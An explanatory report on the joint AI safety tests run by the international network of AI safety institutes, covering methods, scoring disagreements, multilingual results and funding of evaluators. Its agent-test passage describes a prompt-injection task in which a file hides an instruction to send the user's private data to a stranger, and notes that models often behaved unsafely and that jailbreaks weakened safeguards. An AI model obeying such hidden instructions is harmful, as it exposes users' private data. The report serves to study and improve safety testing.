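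The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have published three joint tests, all before the name change.

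| Test | Models | Material | Participants | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a knowledge test in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore, with comments from other members | All three; the US alone ran the 14-language test |
| Multilingual test, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm, in ten languages; a separate cyber strand | All ten members | Singapore ran every language; Japan and Australia each repeated one; the UK ran the cyber strand |
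| Agent test, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two open models for hacking | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Every member except the US | Singapore ran fraud and leaks; the UK, EU AI Office and Australia ran hacking; France and South Korea ran variations |

The institutes chose old public benchmarks for the pilot so they could compare their methods. They gave the same model the same mathematics questions and got scores more than five points apart. After sharing code and reading the transcripts together, they traced the gap to token limits and to how the software picked out the final answer. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one.

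The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams put different amounts of effort into prompting. The model scored 82.7 for the US team, which asked it to reason in steps and refined the instructions. It scored 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, which both used basic instructions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* suggests registering methods in advance and reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies.

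For the multilingual test, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to check whether two models' safeguards still worked outside English, and they mostly did. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. The testers were surprised that the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

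A third AI model also graded the responses, and it disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, reaching 18.9% in Japanese. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful advice, and the grader had based its grade on the warning alone. Reviewers also found faults in the questions. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

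The agent test examined how models used the tools they were given. In one task, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The models behaved safely much less often than in conversation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. AI graders disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

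These averages need interpreting because a model may fail to complete a harmful task only because it lacks the skill. Hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found that the models were also worse at using the tools in Farsi and often began a harmful task without finishing it. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

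In the hacking strand, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes for two open models in mid-2025. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and by March 2026 UK AISI had found newer models still gaining at 50 million tokens. The strand also exposed faulty tasks. One prompt named a file that did not exist, which caused four of the ten attempts at that task to fail. In the report's main analysis, one model got worse at higher randomness settings, but the summary attributes this to the other model.

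### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues went through the three reports and recorded what each of the ten members did. In the table, "designed" means that an institute led a test or contributed new tasks, measures or variations.

| Institute | Tests led | Tests designed | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
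| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led a test also ran the models. The EU AI Office is the only member recorded as running tests but not designing them. Kenya's team, by contrast, wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test but did not run them. Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan team was well placed to spot scoring errors, though it did not control the scoring system.

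Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and argue that more resources on the same terms would not close it. Canada complicates the argument because it is rich but has no recorded design role and ran no models, and its work on Cantonese and Farsi resembles Kenya's on Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues accept that either country may have chosen its role, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The table is better evidence of how members divided the work on three projects than of what each could do alone.

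### What pooling can supply

The clearest gain from joint testing is in languages, since no single institute is likely to employ people who can judge whether answers in Telugu, Korean and Kiswahili are harmful or just garbled. The fraud and leak tasks produced about 2,800 records of agents at work (156 tasks, nine languages, two models). One person would need about 62 working days to read them once, at an assumed ten minutes each.

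Members also share software and methods. The hacking strand used a version of a public benchmark that CAISI had prepared, although the United States took no part. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and published guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents the guidance as a step towards a common understanding of how AI systems behave. Common methods make results easier to compare, which the pilot showed was badly needed.

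A small institute can afford to repeat someone else's test. In the hacking strand, each model had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most about 3 billion tokens per model. At the earlier price of $0.91 per million tokens, that would cost about $2,700.

The cost of computing becomes an obstacle at the frontier, where an evaluation with a billion tokens per attempt would cost about $437,000. The network has no common fund for this. Membership also doesn't bring early access to models, because a developer that lets British testers examine a dangerous model has not agreed to share it with nine other governments. The pilot and the multilingual test used open-weight models that anyone could download, and nothing in the agent test's report suggests that its models were unreleased.

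Security clearances are national too. Membership in the network does not entitle a Japanese or Kenyan official to join a classified American test, and governments are least willing to share the most useful details of a new attack. The joint tests have also done little to improve information sharing about accidents. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

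### Whether project funding is enough

Joint tests are temporary projects that end with a report. Adan and colleagues argue that project funding can pay for a good evaluation but not for a permanent evaluator to test the next model, keep the tasks working and remember why the last result was wrong. They base this on 12 African projects, all of which ran on temporary resources.

Sunbird AI in Uganda tested how much speech data a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It controlled the whole study, but a foundation grant paid for the computing. Lelapa AI in South Africa used free Microsoft credits to run eight high-end processors. IrokoBench, which tests models in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of support. Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions in six African languages, is the most awkward case because its team tested OpenAI's models with free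 credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked there.

None of the 12 could show all three of a permanent team, dedicated computing and a mandate lasting several years. Adan and colleagues credit Kenya's institute with the team and the mandate but not the computing. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) casts some doubt even on that, because it states that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya already belonged to the network. Adan and Wiaterek co-authored both papers. Kenya may have built up its office between the two papers, or the papers may differ in what they count as an institute.

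The 12 cases show that temporary funding is precarious, but not that permanent funding would have produced better tests, because the sample contains no permanently funded evaluator. Most of the cases are also academic studies that were never meant to become institutes. Hardware shortages were not always the problem. In a Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries, the analysis ran on a single ordinary graphics card, yet the African hospitals supplied images and had no recorded part in it.

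Specialising is one way around the problem. An institute that studies how models behave in its own languages needs native speakers and a few thousand dollars of computing, and it could hire much of that help by the project. Canada's Farsi team produced one of the agent test's most useful findings, though there is no record that it ran a model. But the finding is a prediction about more capable models, so someone will have to check it later, when a team hired for one project will probably have dispersed.

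A small country can also rely on a larger partner's results, as most did with Mythos Preview. This makes sense for hacking, since a flaw in widely used software is much the same in every country. It works less well for fraud in Kiswahili, which the partner may never test. The partner also needs access to the model and permission to publish its results. Britain lost its early access for about six weeks in autumn 2026, and the White House has restricted CAISI's reports since June.

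The case for permanent funding is therefore stronger for staff than for computing hardware. Without a supercomputer, two or three permanent specialists could read a British report, notice that a token limit was too low, rerun part of the test on a public model and call in translators when needed. An institute without such specialists could still take part in the next joint test, but it would have to accept its partner's figure without checking it, as it might have done with Singapore's 89.9%.
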